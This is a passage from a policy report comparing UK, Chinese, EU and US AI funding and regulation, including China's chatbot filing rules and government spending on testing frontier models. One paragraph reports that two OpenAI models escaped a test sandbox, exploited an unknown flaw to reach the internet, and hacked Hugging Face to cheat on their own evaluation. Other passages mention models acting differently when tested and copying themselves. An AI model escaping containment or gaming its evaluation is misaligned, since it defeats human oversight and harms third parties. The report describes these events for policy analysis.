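The case for this approach is strongest for familiar uses of AI. The MHRA already understands medical devices, and it can update its guidance on X-ray software without waiting for Parliament to agree on rules for chatbots, lenders and employers. The EU tried to cover all of these in one law, then had to postpone many of the law's requirements.

Ministers also worry about losing access to foreign products. The business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said in December that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Apple's delayed launch of AI features in the EU shows that this can happen. But in the dispute over Grok, X changed its product and stayed in Britain. The concern also applies mostly to developers of frontier models, so it is little reason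 not to regulate a British landlord who uses software to choose tenants.

Critics disagree about which gap in UK regulation matters most. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) concentrates on frontier models and lists ten gaps, including the lack of any power to stop a dangerous release. The AI Security Institute can test a model only if the company cooperates. The committee also argues that safeguards need not reduce growth. It cites an OECD estimate that AI could raise annual productivity growth by 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, and argues that Britain will get the full benefit only if people trust AI enough to use it. The Treasury used the same estimate to support its spending.

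Campaigners are more concerned with current uses. Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) warns that AI systems are making discrimination worse, and its signatories want an independent regulator with enough money and power to hold companies to account. The human rights committee also wants a single AI regulator, and would ban using AI to infer people's emotions, which the EU has banned at work and in schools.

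A new law would not solve the shortage of staff and money that regulators described to the committee in February 2026. Narayan made a similar point in his speech at Imperial, saying that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until it created inspectors to enforce them in 1833. This is a good argument for building up institutions before writing more rules, but the October package builds them up only for security. None of its named lines funds the regulators who check hospital software, lending decisions or hiring tools.

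## What does China fund, and which AI uses does it regulate?

China's central government sets the goals for AI, but much of the money comes from provinces, cities, state banks and investment funds, and no public budget shows the total. China regulates AI through a series of binding rules rather than a general law like the EU's. These rules apply mostly to public-facing services and also control what content those services may show users.

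### Three plans

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The council expected the core AI industry to be worth 150 billion yuan in 2020 and 1 trillion yuan, roughly $140 billion, in 2030. In response, at least two regional governments pledged 100 billion yuan each, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2019).

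The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), usually called AI Plus, is mainly about getting people and firms to use AI. The United States Studies Centre, an Australian research group, describes it as a continuation of the 2017 plan. AI Plus covers science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. It sets a target for "new generation" smart devices and AI agents to reach a penetration rate above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. The State Council did not say what these are percentages of. Its list of smart devices includes phones, cars and home appliances, so buying a new phone with an AI assistant could count towards the target even if nobody uses the assistant.

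Ministries then write narrower plans. The plan for factories sets a target of 1,000 "benchmark" companies for others to copy, according to *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, translated by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In June 2026 the industry ministry set 17 tasks for combining AI with communications networks, according to Global Times' *China’s top industry regulator issues guidelines* (2026).

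The five-year plan for 2026–2030, published in March 2026, mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous plan, according to the economist Martin Chorzempa in DigiChina's specialist forum *Technology in China’s 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). Yet Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued". These descriptions can both be true because the plan refers only briefly to exploring artificial general intelligence and gives far more space to using AI in existing industries and making fuller use of the data centres China already has.

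### How the money reaches a company

Some Chinese local governments subsidise both AI computing and the electricity it uses. Start-ups in some cities can get compute vouchers, which pay part of the bill for rented computing. Shanghai announced 600 million yuan of these vouchers in July 2025. Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have cut power bills by up to half for data centres that run on Chinese chips, which need more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work.

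A state bank might also lend to the start-up. Bank loans to small and medium technology firms reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, according to DigiChina, though these firms work on much more than AI.

A start-up can also sell shares to a state-backed guidance fund. *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy* (Wang) explains how these funds became so important. Deals involving foreign investors fell from 54.8 percent of Chinese venture capital by value in 2018 to about 20 percent in 2023. Private Chinese investors also pulled back, after new financial rules and a crackdown on technology companies. In 2024, state-owned investors supplied 82 percent of the new money in venture funds. *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports a debate about how to balance risk and innovation when so much of the money belongs to the state.

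The main national funds for AI and chips are:

| Fund | Started | Size | Invests in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fund, phase one | 2014 | 138.7 billion yuan | Chip makers and their suppliers |
| Chip fund, phase two | 2019 | 204 billion yuan | The same |
| Chip fund, phase three | 2024 | 344 billion yuan | The same, with more for AI chips |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60 billion yuan | Young AI companies, from computing to self-driving cars |
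| National venture guidance fund | Late 2025 | 100 billion yuan | Chips, quantum technology, medicines, AI and other priorities |

These sums overlap, because part of the AI fund's money came from phase three of the chip fund. Officials also hope the venture guidance fund will attract a trillion yuan, ten times its own size, from regional governments and private investors.

National funds seldom choose companies themselves. They put money into regional funds, which put it into smaller funds, often run by private managers. Wang argues that this makes everyone plan for the shorter term. A national fund may plan for 15 to 20 years, but local officials change posts every three to five and want results before they leave. Many also require companies to spend money locally. More than 80 percent of Chinese venture and private-equity deals require the company to buy back the investor's shares, with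 interest, if it misses a target such as listing on the stock market by a set date. In about two thirds of cases, the founder is personally liable. Such an investment is closer to a loan than to the US government's stake in Intel.

### From a fund's target to money spent

Foreign accounts often treat the size of a guidance fund as money the government has spent. Acharya and Arnold (2019), in *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending*, a CSET study, showed how far apart the two can be. They listed 48 funds that seemed to focus on AI or other strategic technologies and worked down from the funds' targets:

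Announced targets: $628 billion

Raised by late 2018, at most a third: $209 billion

Invested in 2018, at about 20 percent a year: $40 billion

Invested in AI: $2–8 billion

The final figure is at most 1.3 percent of the first, and it rests on generous assumptions. The 20 percent rate came from the chip fund, which invested unusually fast. Acharya and Arnold also assumed that the funds were twice as focused on AI as the government's research programmes. They suspected that the true figure was lower.

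Funds have since come closer to their targets. According to figures Wang cites, 2,023 guidance funds had 6.44 trillion yuan committed at the end of 2024, or 62 percent of their 10.39 trillion yuan target. "Committed" means the capital each fund has registered, which its investors may not have paid in yet. The funds then spend it over many years and in many industries.

### What the estimates count

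Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, tried to measure the money by tracing the investments of government funds through up to four layers of ownership. Most figures for recent years are forecasts. Tech Wire Asia (2025) reports one by Bank of America, and Radar Digital's *China doubles AI investment to US$ 139 billion* summarises one by the consultancy Rhodium Group. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) examines the origin of an official projection.

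| Source | Scope | Figure | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acharya and Arnold | Government AI research, 2018 | $2.0–8.4 billion | Estimated |
| Beraja and colleagues | Government funds' investments in AI firms, 2000–2023 | $184 billion | Invested, on a wide definition of AI |
| OECD | Venture capital from all investors in AI firms, 2025 | $13.9 billion | Invested |
| Tech Wire Asia | Government capital spending on AI, 2025 | $56 billion | Forecast |
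| Radar Digital | Spending on AI infrastructure by 13 companies, 2026 | $139 billion | Forecast |
| Trivium China | National data infrastructure, all investors, over five years | About $295 billion | Projected |

To estimate AI research spending, Acharya and Arnold took the Finance Ministry's totals for 2018 and read a sample of project descriptions from two large programmes to see how much concerned AI. They put AI's share at 1 to 3 percent of basic research and 3 to 10 percent of applied research and development.

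Basic research: 64.9 billion yuan × 1–3% = about 0.65–2 billion yuan

Applied research and development: 371.8 billion yuan × 3–10% = about 11–37 billion yuan

They had no figures for the armed forces, so they assumed that AI also received 1 to 10 percent of military research spending. That added between 1.8 billion and 19 billion yuan. They had "very low certainty" in the total and advised readers to trust only its order of magnitude.

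AI's share of the funding is also disputed. The Science & Technology Policy Institute, an American government research centre, put it at 0.7 percent of the main applied programme, while CSET had found between 3 and 13 percent before rounding. The institute concluded that nobody could credibly estimate the wider civilian total. CSET later used a different method to estimate military spending, reading more than 18,300 contracts. It arrived at $1.6–2.7 billion a year for AI-related technology, according to the South China Morning Post.

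China Banking News' *How China plans to fund its quest for AI dominance* gives the 2025 science and technology budget as 1.24 trillion yuan, about 49 percent more than in 2018. If AI's share had stayed the same as in 2018, government spending on AI research would have been between 20 billion and 86 billion yuan in 2025, or roughly $3–12 billion. AI's share has almost certainly risen since then, so the true figure is probably higher than this estimate.

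Bank of America's $56 billion is much larger because it covers capital spending, such as data centres. The figure also depends on who counts as the government. China Banking News cites a Renmin University forecast that large technology and telecoms companies would invest 490 billion yuan (about $68 billion) in AI in 2025. Bank of America's total for the whole country was $84–98 billion. If both are right, only $16–30 billion is left for everyone else, including the government, which is well below $56 billion. This may be partly because the three big telecoms operators are state-owned, so one analyst can count their servers as public investment and another as corporate.

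Government spending on AI research in China is likely in the billions or low tens of billions of dollars a year. State funding for all AI, including chips and data centres, is probably in the tens of billions. Both ranges are too uncertain to rank China precisely against the United States.

### Three headline totals and their sources

The most influential claim may have been that China would spend $70 billion a year on AI by 2020. MIT Technology Review traced it to a 2018 speech by an American general but could not find her source. Acharya and Arnold note that she had not said the money was public or for research. Commentators added both claims later.

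A more recent total comes from SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a Stanford University brief, which reports that government venture funds invested $912 billion in a decade. This matches the introduction of the paper by Beraja and colleagues, but the paper's data section describes the $912 billion as the funds' total capital. Either way, the figure covers every industry, and AI firms received $184 billion.

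The $184 billion figure is also less reliable than it looks, because it rests on a broad definition of an AI firm. Beraja and colleagues searched company registrations for terms that included "big data", "robotics" and "automation", and found 1.4 million AI firms. These could include a maker of automatic packing machines, and a fund's entire investment in it would count. The definition appears to make a large difference. The OECD put venture capital from all investors in Chinese AI firms at $13.9 billion in 2025, while $184 billion spread evenly over just the last nine years of the study would be about $20 billion a year from government funds alone.

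In June 2026, news reports described a new five-year plan worth 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) for a national network of data centres. *China drafts a $295bn AI data-centre plan to shut out Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026) reported that 80 percent of the technology would be Chinese. *China prepares two trillion yuan plan to fund nationwide AI build-out* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that government agencies were still drafting the plan. Trivium China found the same sum in a January 2025 press conference, where officials said that building the country's data infrastructure would "drive" about 2 trillion yuan of investment in total. That figure was a projection of investment from all sources, and the government had not promised to pay it.

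The projection has since grown. Radar Digital reports that China's economic planning agency now expects about 4 trillion yuan of investment in computing infrastructure between 2026 and 2030, or 800 billion a year on average. Rhodium expects 13 companies alone to invest 932 billion yuan in 2026. That exceeds the official yearly average, so the two figures must cover different things, perhaps because some of the companies' data centres are abroad. Even so, companies could account for most of the official figure without any new public money.

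### Rules on what the public sees

Many observers call China's regulation "vertical", because it deals with one kind of technology at a time, and the EU's "horizontal" (Yu, 2026, *China's Approach to AI*). The Cyberspace Administration, which also oversees online censorship, leads on most of the rules.

| Rule | In effect | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Users can switch off personalised feeds; no unfair price differences based on a customer's profile |
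| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | January 2023 | Consent from people whose face or voice is edited, and labels on content that could mislead |
| Generative AI | August 2023 | Lawful training data, and checks before a public service opens |
| AI content labels | September 2025 | A visible label and a hidden one in the file |
| Cybersecurity Law amendments | January 2026 | State support for AI, with risk monitoring and ethical standards |
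| Humanlike companions | Draft published December 2025 | Protection against dependence and emotional manipulation |

The first set of rules also protects couriers by requiring delivery companies to consider their pay and rest when software assigns orders. But the generative AI rules also ban content that undermines state power or national unity, and require services to uphold "core socialist values". The same system stops chatbots from explaining how to build a bomb and from discussing the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989.

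The amendments to the Cybersecurity Law added a short article on AI to a major national statute. The article mostly sets out principles, so companies still have to look to the more detailed rules for their duties. The State Council listed a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 but dropped it in 2025. Under AI Plus, the government promises only to "advance legislative work" on AI and to improve the existing system of filing and security assessment.

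### One chatbot, from filing to release

Under China's generative AI rules, a start-up that wants to offer a language model it has trained to the public as a homework helper must assess the service's security and file it with the authorities. The rules would not apply if the start-up used the model only inside the company.

China's technical standard for assessing generative AI services requires providers to reject any training data source with more than 5 percent illegal or harmful material, and to check a sample of at least 4,000 items by hand. Providers must also prepare a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from political content to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets.

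The start-up then tests the chatbot on a sample of 1,000 questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should not answer. It must also refuse no more than 5 percent of a separate set of harmless questions, some of them about Chinese politics and history. Without the limit on refusing harmless questions, a company could pass by making a chatbot that refuses almost everything.

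The start-up sends the results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can run its own tests on the chatbot and ask for changes before passing the file to the national office. The law calls this a filing, but it works much like a licence because the service can't open until the authorities accept it. The national office had accepted 302 generative AI services by the end of 2024. If the start-up had built its product on another company's accepted model, it could have used a simpler local registration.

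The start-up must also file its algorithm separately within ten working days of launch. Once the homework helper is open, it must label what it produces. If a pupil downloads an AI picture of a volcano, for example, the picture must carry a visible mark and the file must contain hidden data about its origin. If the pupil posts the picture on a social network, the network must check for that data and tell other users that the picture is AI-generated. The start-up must also remove any illegal content, correct the model and report the matter.

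If the start-up gave the helper a name and a personality and sold it as a friend, China's December 2025 draft rules on companions would also apply. The start-up would have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and get a guardian's consent before a child could use the helper for emotional support. A member of staff would have to take over the conversation if a user spoke of suicide. New York and California already require similar reminders, but neither state requires a human to step in.

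These rules cover what chatbots tell the public more thoroughly than decisions about individuals. A Chinese employer's private hiring software would probably fall outside the generative AI rules. A rejected applicant could rely on the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which gives people the right to an explanation of important automated decisions and the right to refuse those made only by machine. But the employer has no equivalent of the detailed file that the EU will require from the software's maker.

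Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor writing for DigiChina, says Chinese officials at first let a technology grow, then step in quickly once a risk becomes visible. This approach is called "trigger-based" in the new five-year plan. For self-driving cars, officials instead wrote special rules early so that companies could test on public roads. Robotaxis now run in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. Zhang's account fits business uses of AI better than public chatbots, which face more checks before release in China than in the United States or Britain.

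### Strong models, idle data centres

Chinese developers have produced models close to the best American ones, and many are free to download. Prabhakar and colleagues cite assessments from mid-2026 that put the leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind. In March 2026, Chinese models accounted for about 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face, according to Wang. Competition among more than a hundred developers cut the price of using Chinese models by over 90 percent.

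It is less clear that China has adopted AI faster than other countries. CSIS's *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race* cites a Microsoft estimate from November 2025 that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States. A McKinsey survey from earlier that year found similar rates of 56 percent in Greater China and 57 percent in North America. Neither source shows a higher rate of use in China, though it may well have more users in total.

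Chinese local governments proposed more than 500 data-centre projects in 2023 and 2024. Wang reports that many centres have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 percent of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects. In November 2026, a Communist Party newspaper reported that 71.4 percent of racks nationwide were occupied, although the servers in an occupied rack may do very little work. The newspaper also criticised local officials who had bought land and chips before finding customers, according to Radar Digital.

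Wang argues that the waste and the success both come from every province funding whatever Beijing names as a priority. Most of the companies fail, but the survivors are strong enough, and their prices low enough, to sell abroad, as happened with electric cars. This is a convincing account of how an industry grows, but it doesn't show that the public got good value, because local governments bear much of the cost of the companies that failed.

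Evidence on the effects of government funding is mixed. Beraja and colleagues found that AI firms backed by government funds increased their software output by about 500 percent after the investment, faster than privately backed firms. But the privately backed firms already had three times as much software when they received their money. Where both kinds of fund invested in a firm, the government invested first in 71 percent of cases, so its choices may have guided private investors, though good firms might have found private money anyway. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, used money from its founder's hedge fund to build the models that made it famous.

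It trained one of them on the weaker chips that Nvidia designed for China. More money can't easily end this dependence on Nvidia. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China argues in the DigiChina forum that the state can do little more to speed up research on advanced chips, so the five-year plan concentrates on using existing ones better, by sending work to data centres with spare capacity. That will help only if the spare machines are good enough. Many local centres bought mid-range or weaker chips, which are no longer powerful enough for large models, while the most advanced chips remain scarce. China also aims to quadruple its AI computing capacity by 2030, according to China Money Network's *China’s Ambitious Plan to Quadruple AI Computing Capacity by 2030* (2026). A target for total capacity could tempt local officials to buy more mid-range or weaker chips.

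## How much attention goes to current applications, and how much to transformative AI?

Governments give far more attention to current applications than to transformative AI in most of their strategies, hearings and budgets. Law is a partial exception, because the EU, California and New York have adopted binding rules for the most capable models. The words in official documents, the money in budgets and the duties in law are all imperfect measures of attention, and their results differ.

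### What strategies and hearings discuss

In *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, Faveri and Bhasin (2026) analysed 74 national strategies and three regional ones, including the EU's. They listed the goals, approaches and principles that recurred in the texts, then recorded which of these each strategy contained.

| Element | National strategies that include it (of 74) |
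|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

The study's main findings include neither general AI nor catastrophic risk. Its list of themes came from the strategies themselves, so a theme common to many of them would probably have appeared. But much of the evidence is old, since 68 of the 95 countries with a strategy had published one by the end of 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release. The study also excludes strategies not written in English, and a government may put its security concerns in a separate defence plan. Finally, the study records only whether a theme is present, so one sentence on human rights counts as much as a chapter.

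Hearings are a better guide to what legislators worry about now. Stanford HAI counted 18 witnesses at AI-related hearings in the US Congress in 2022, 131 in 2023 and 102 in 2025. Since 2017, 113 witnesses have testified on general AI governance and 74 on national security and defence. The count has no category for frontier or transformative AI, so most discussion of it probably falls under general governance. For example, at a Senate hearing on principles for regulation in July 2023, the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell warned about losing control of advanced AI.

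Of 283 House witnesses, 60 spoke on general governance. Even if all 60 had discussed nothing but transformative AI, they would make up only 21 percent of the total. This limit is rough because some of the 49 security witnesses may also have raised transformative AI, though others will have talked about drones or procurement.

Counting terms such as "superintelligence" or "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is less reliable. Because Trump told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for all AI, a word count of American documents would suggest a surge of interest in September 2026, even if no policy had changed. AGI usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, but the usual Chinese term for it, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot.

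*President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, a White House web page, lists eleven orders from his second term. Only the order of June 2, 2026, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", has advanced AI or security in its title. The others mostly concern near-term matters, such as data-centre permits, exports, schools and childhood cancer. Yet the administration also predicts transformative AI in its rhetoric, promising "an industrial revolution, an information revolution, and a renaissance—all at once" in the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

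### The offices that test frontier models

The clearest example of public spending on advanced AI is the funding of government offices that test frontier models. Their staff might check whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen, or whether it behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

| Body | Money | Staff | Can it compel companies to cooperate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £240 million allocated to 2029 or 2030; £120 million more announced in October 2026 | Over 100 technical staff | No |
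| US testing centre in the Commerce Department | Up to $10 million appropriated for 2026 | No permanent head | No |
| Safety unit of the EU's AI Office | No separate budget published | 36 to 40 | Yes, since August 2026 |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | No budget published | A network of existing institutes | No |

Britain spends the most, with £240 million over four years for its AI Security Institute, or about £60 million a year. The four-year total is nearly six times the full amount the government announced for its AI Exemplars. But counting the institute's whole budget as attention to transformative AI overstates the amount, because some of its work concerns AI that people already use. It has studied how chatbots persuade people, and it has measured how well open-weight models, which anyone can download, perform at hacking. It found that recent open-weight models matched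 the best closed models of four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than in most of 2025.

The American centre has about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. It has stopped publishing its test results. Two former officials said the administration had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees will soften its findings to please the industry, while others hope a closer link to the President will bring it more money.

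Congress may give the centre more money. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill that would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 but would not appropriate the money. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that level "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed.

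The EU has legal powers but few people to use them. Press counts between July and October 2026 put the unit's staff at 36 to about 40. A study by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

China's association, launched in February 2025, links universities, state-backed laboratories and a government think tank. Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, concluded that its founders built it mainly to represent China in international discussions, so it is only a loose counterpart to the British institute. Chinese regulators test chatbots before release, but mostly to check what the chatbots tell the public.

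All these sums are small compared with spending on adoption and infrastructure. Kovac reported that the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, which is 500 times the American centre's annual budget. Much of this is redirected money that agencies may spend over several years, but even a tenth of it would be 50 times the centre's annual budget.

### Where to put the money for compute

The comparison depends heavily on how compute spending is classified. The same public data centre can run a hospital's scheduling software and help train a frontier model, and budgets rarely separate the two uses.

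Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan allocates £240 million of its £2 billion to the AI Security Institute. Ministers also promised about £1 billion for public compute in 2025, which appears to come from the same total.

Compute counted as near-term: £240 million ÷ £2 billion = 12%

Compute counted as transformative: (£240 million + £1 billion) ÷ £2 billion = 62%

The swing is even larger for the EU and the United States. For the EU row below, the safety unit is assumed to have 40 staff who each cost €150,000 a year, or €6 million a year in total.

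| Money compared | Share for advanced AI without compute | Share with compute |
|---|---|---|
| UK: the Action Plan | 12% | 62% |
| EU: Apply AI (€1 billion), the first gigafactory commitment (€1 billion) and the safety unit | 0.3% | 50% |
| US: the Pentagon's AI request for 2027 ($53.4 billion) and the testing centre | 0.02% | 86% |

The rows cover different things, so readers cannot use them to rank the three governments. Congress has also not funded most of the American request. There is no comparable total for China, but its 344 billion yuan chip fund would raise the same question.

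Only some compute spending belongs in the transformative AI share. The EU designed its gigafactories to train frontier models, so leaving them out understates its interest in very capable AI. But the Pentagon's request includes container-sized computers for units in the field, which have little to do with transformative AI. Including compute also changes what the share measures, from mostly spending on understanding and controlling advanced AI to mostly spending on building AI. A government could have a share of 86 percent with compute included and still have almost nobody able to test what it had built.

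### Binding rules for frontier models

Three laws now set duties for companies that train the largest models. Each uses the number of calculations used in training as a rough stand-in for capability.

| Law | In effect | Training threshold | Deadline to report a serious incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for "systemic risk" | August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | 10²⁵ operations | 2 to 15 days, under a voluntary code | €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
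| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 10²⁶ operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

A developer that trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore have duties in the EU but none under the two American laws. Fixed thresholds also become less effective over time, because better training methods let companies reach the same capability with fewer operations, and a dangerous model may fall below the threshold. The European Commission can designate a model below the EU threshold if it is capable enough.

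The EU's duties for these models start before release. The developer must notify the Commission, test the model (including by attacking it as a malicious user might), reduce the risks it finds and protect the model from theft. The Commission's list of systemic risks includes weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber attacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to *EU unveils global AI watchdog team as landmark AI Act takes effect* (2026). A voluntary code of practice explains how to meet the duties. Companies that refuse to sign it, as Meta did, must show compliance in another way.

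For the first year the Commission could not enforce any of this. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models for testing, order companies to reduce risks and impose fines, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's website. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

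The most serious test case came in July, just before those powers took effect, when two OpenAI models broke out of a secure test environment and used an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to cheat on their own evaluation. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) calls it the first documented case of its kind. It's unclear whether the EU can act on it, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission may still try. Reuters (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month.

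California's law deals more directly with what happens inside AI labs. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The law defines catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in one incident. It also protects employees who report such dangers. New York's law largely copies this structure, but it gives companies less time to report incidents and sets up an office to oversee the companies.

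None of the three laws requires a company to get permission before it releases a model. The American laws let each company decide how much risk is acceptable, then punish it if it fails to publish its plan or misleads the public. These requirements are much weaker than those an aircraft maker faces, and only slightly stronger than what the largest AI companies had already promised. But when a competitor gets ahead, a company will find it harder to drop a public promise that a state can enforce.

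### Promises in Washington, guidance in Beijing

The US federal government relies on voluntary promises from companies. Trump's June 2026 order on AI security could not change that, because a president can't use an order to impose duties on companies without authorisation from Congress. In September he and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.

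In December, the accord was given deadlines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors should apply, are due by January 31, 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring them. In November, ABC News reported that the administration had not said how it would monitor the accord. The obvious body to do so is the Commerce Department's testing centre, which has $10 million in funding.

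China has guidance on frontier risks too. In September 2025 a national standards committee working under the Cyberspace Administration issued the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that AI could escape human control or help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and recommends safeguards, but sets no penalties. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a more detailed *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It proposes "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should never cross. For example, a company might treat a model's ability to copy itself in a test as a yellow line and tighten security before going further.

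China's binding rules have a different focus. None of the 31 risks in its chatbot standard concerns loss of control, though a 2024 version advised companies to watch for deception and self-replication as longer-term dangers.

### Is China racing to general AI?

American officials often justify both light rules and large budgets by pointing to China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. That argument is much weaker if China is not trying to reach AGI.

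Some Chinese companies are clearly trying to build AGI. DeepSeek's founder has named it as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that he was aiming beyond it, at superintelligence. The government's intentions are harder to establish. AI Plus sets targets for adoption, the new five-year plan mentions general AI only briefly, and local governments have spread mid-range chips across hundreds of data centres. A government racing to train the most capable model would more likely gather its best chips in a few places.

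Two objections weaken this reading. First, China lacks advanced chips, so it would have to emphasise applications whether or not it wanted AGI. Its behaviour under export controls is therefore weak evidence of what it would do without them. Second, *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a CSET study, argues that China is pursuing general AI by another route. In this account, AI that operates throughout a city, in robots, vehicles and public services, could learn from the physical world in ways that a language model cannot. Spending on adoption would then also fund general AI.

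There is stronger evidence of a race among companies than of one run by the Chinese state. American rhetoric is not always about AGI either. On its web page, the White House says the country is in a "race to achieve global dominance", but it expects whoever has the largest AI ecosystem to win. China's adoption targets fit well with this kind of contest for market share.

### How the balance moved from 2023 to 2026

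Frontier risks first became a major subject of diplomacy in 2023. In October, President Biden ordered companies to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. In November, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI at a summit in Britain. Prabhakar and colleagues recount that the Seoul summit of May 2024 added voluntary commitments by companies and cooperation between public institutes.

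Attention then moved towards growth. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The next month, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, which was called an "action" summit rather than a "safety" summit like Bletchley. Both countries also dropped "safety" from the names of their testing institutes that year. But legislators continued to regulate frontier models. The EU's duties began in August 2025, and California's governor signed SB 53 in September.

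Events in 2026 brought attention back to frontier risks. After the attack on Hugging Face, more than 70 British legislators asked the Prime Minister to support a ban on superintelligence, but the government refused (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Finland and Norway led a call by 22 countries for an international body to monitor AI safety. On November 29 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham about the growing use of AI to build the next generation of models. It said that AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months", and that it saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

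Burnham presented the letter to a parliamentary committee the next day and repeated his call for a G20 agreement on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). The institute was "highly uncertain" about its central warning that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Leaders also remain divided. Trump has called existential risk from AI a "hoax", as Uuk notes, though he signed the accord with companies in the same period.

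Government budgets have shifted towards transformative AI less than speeches have. Most of the security money in Britain's October package went to cyber defence and biosecurity, where the threats already exist, and the American centre's funding is still $10 million.

### Does concern about the future displace present harms?

Critics have argued that talk of human extinction distracts people from harms such as biased hiring software. The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments on about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, or about AI's benefits. All then rated how much various risks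 worried them.

Reading headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of concern to divide between the two. Participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they had read.

The survey is weaker evidence about governments. Participants could tick "very concerned" for every risk without having to choose between them, but a minister has one bill to bring to Parliament and an agency has a fixed number of engineers. Participants also read a few headlines once, whereas officials hear from lobbyists and advisers for years. Concern in a survey may not affect what voters demand or what governments do.

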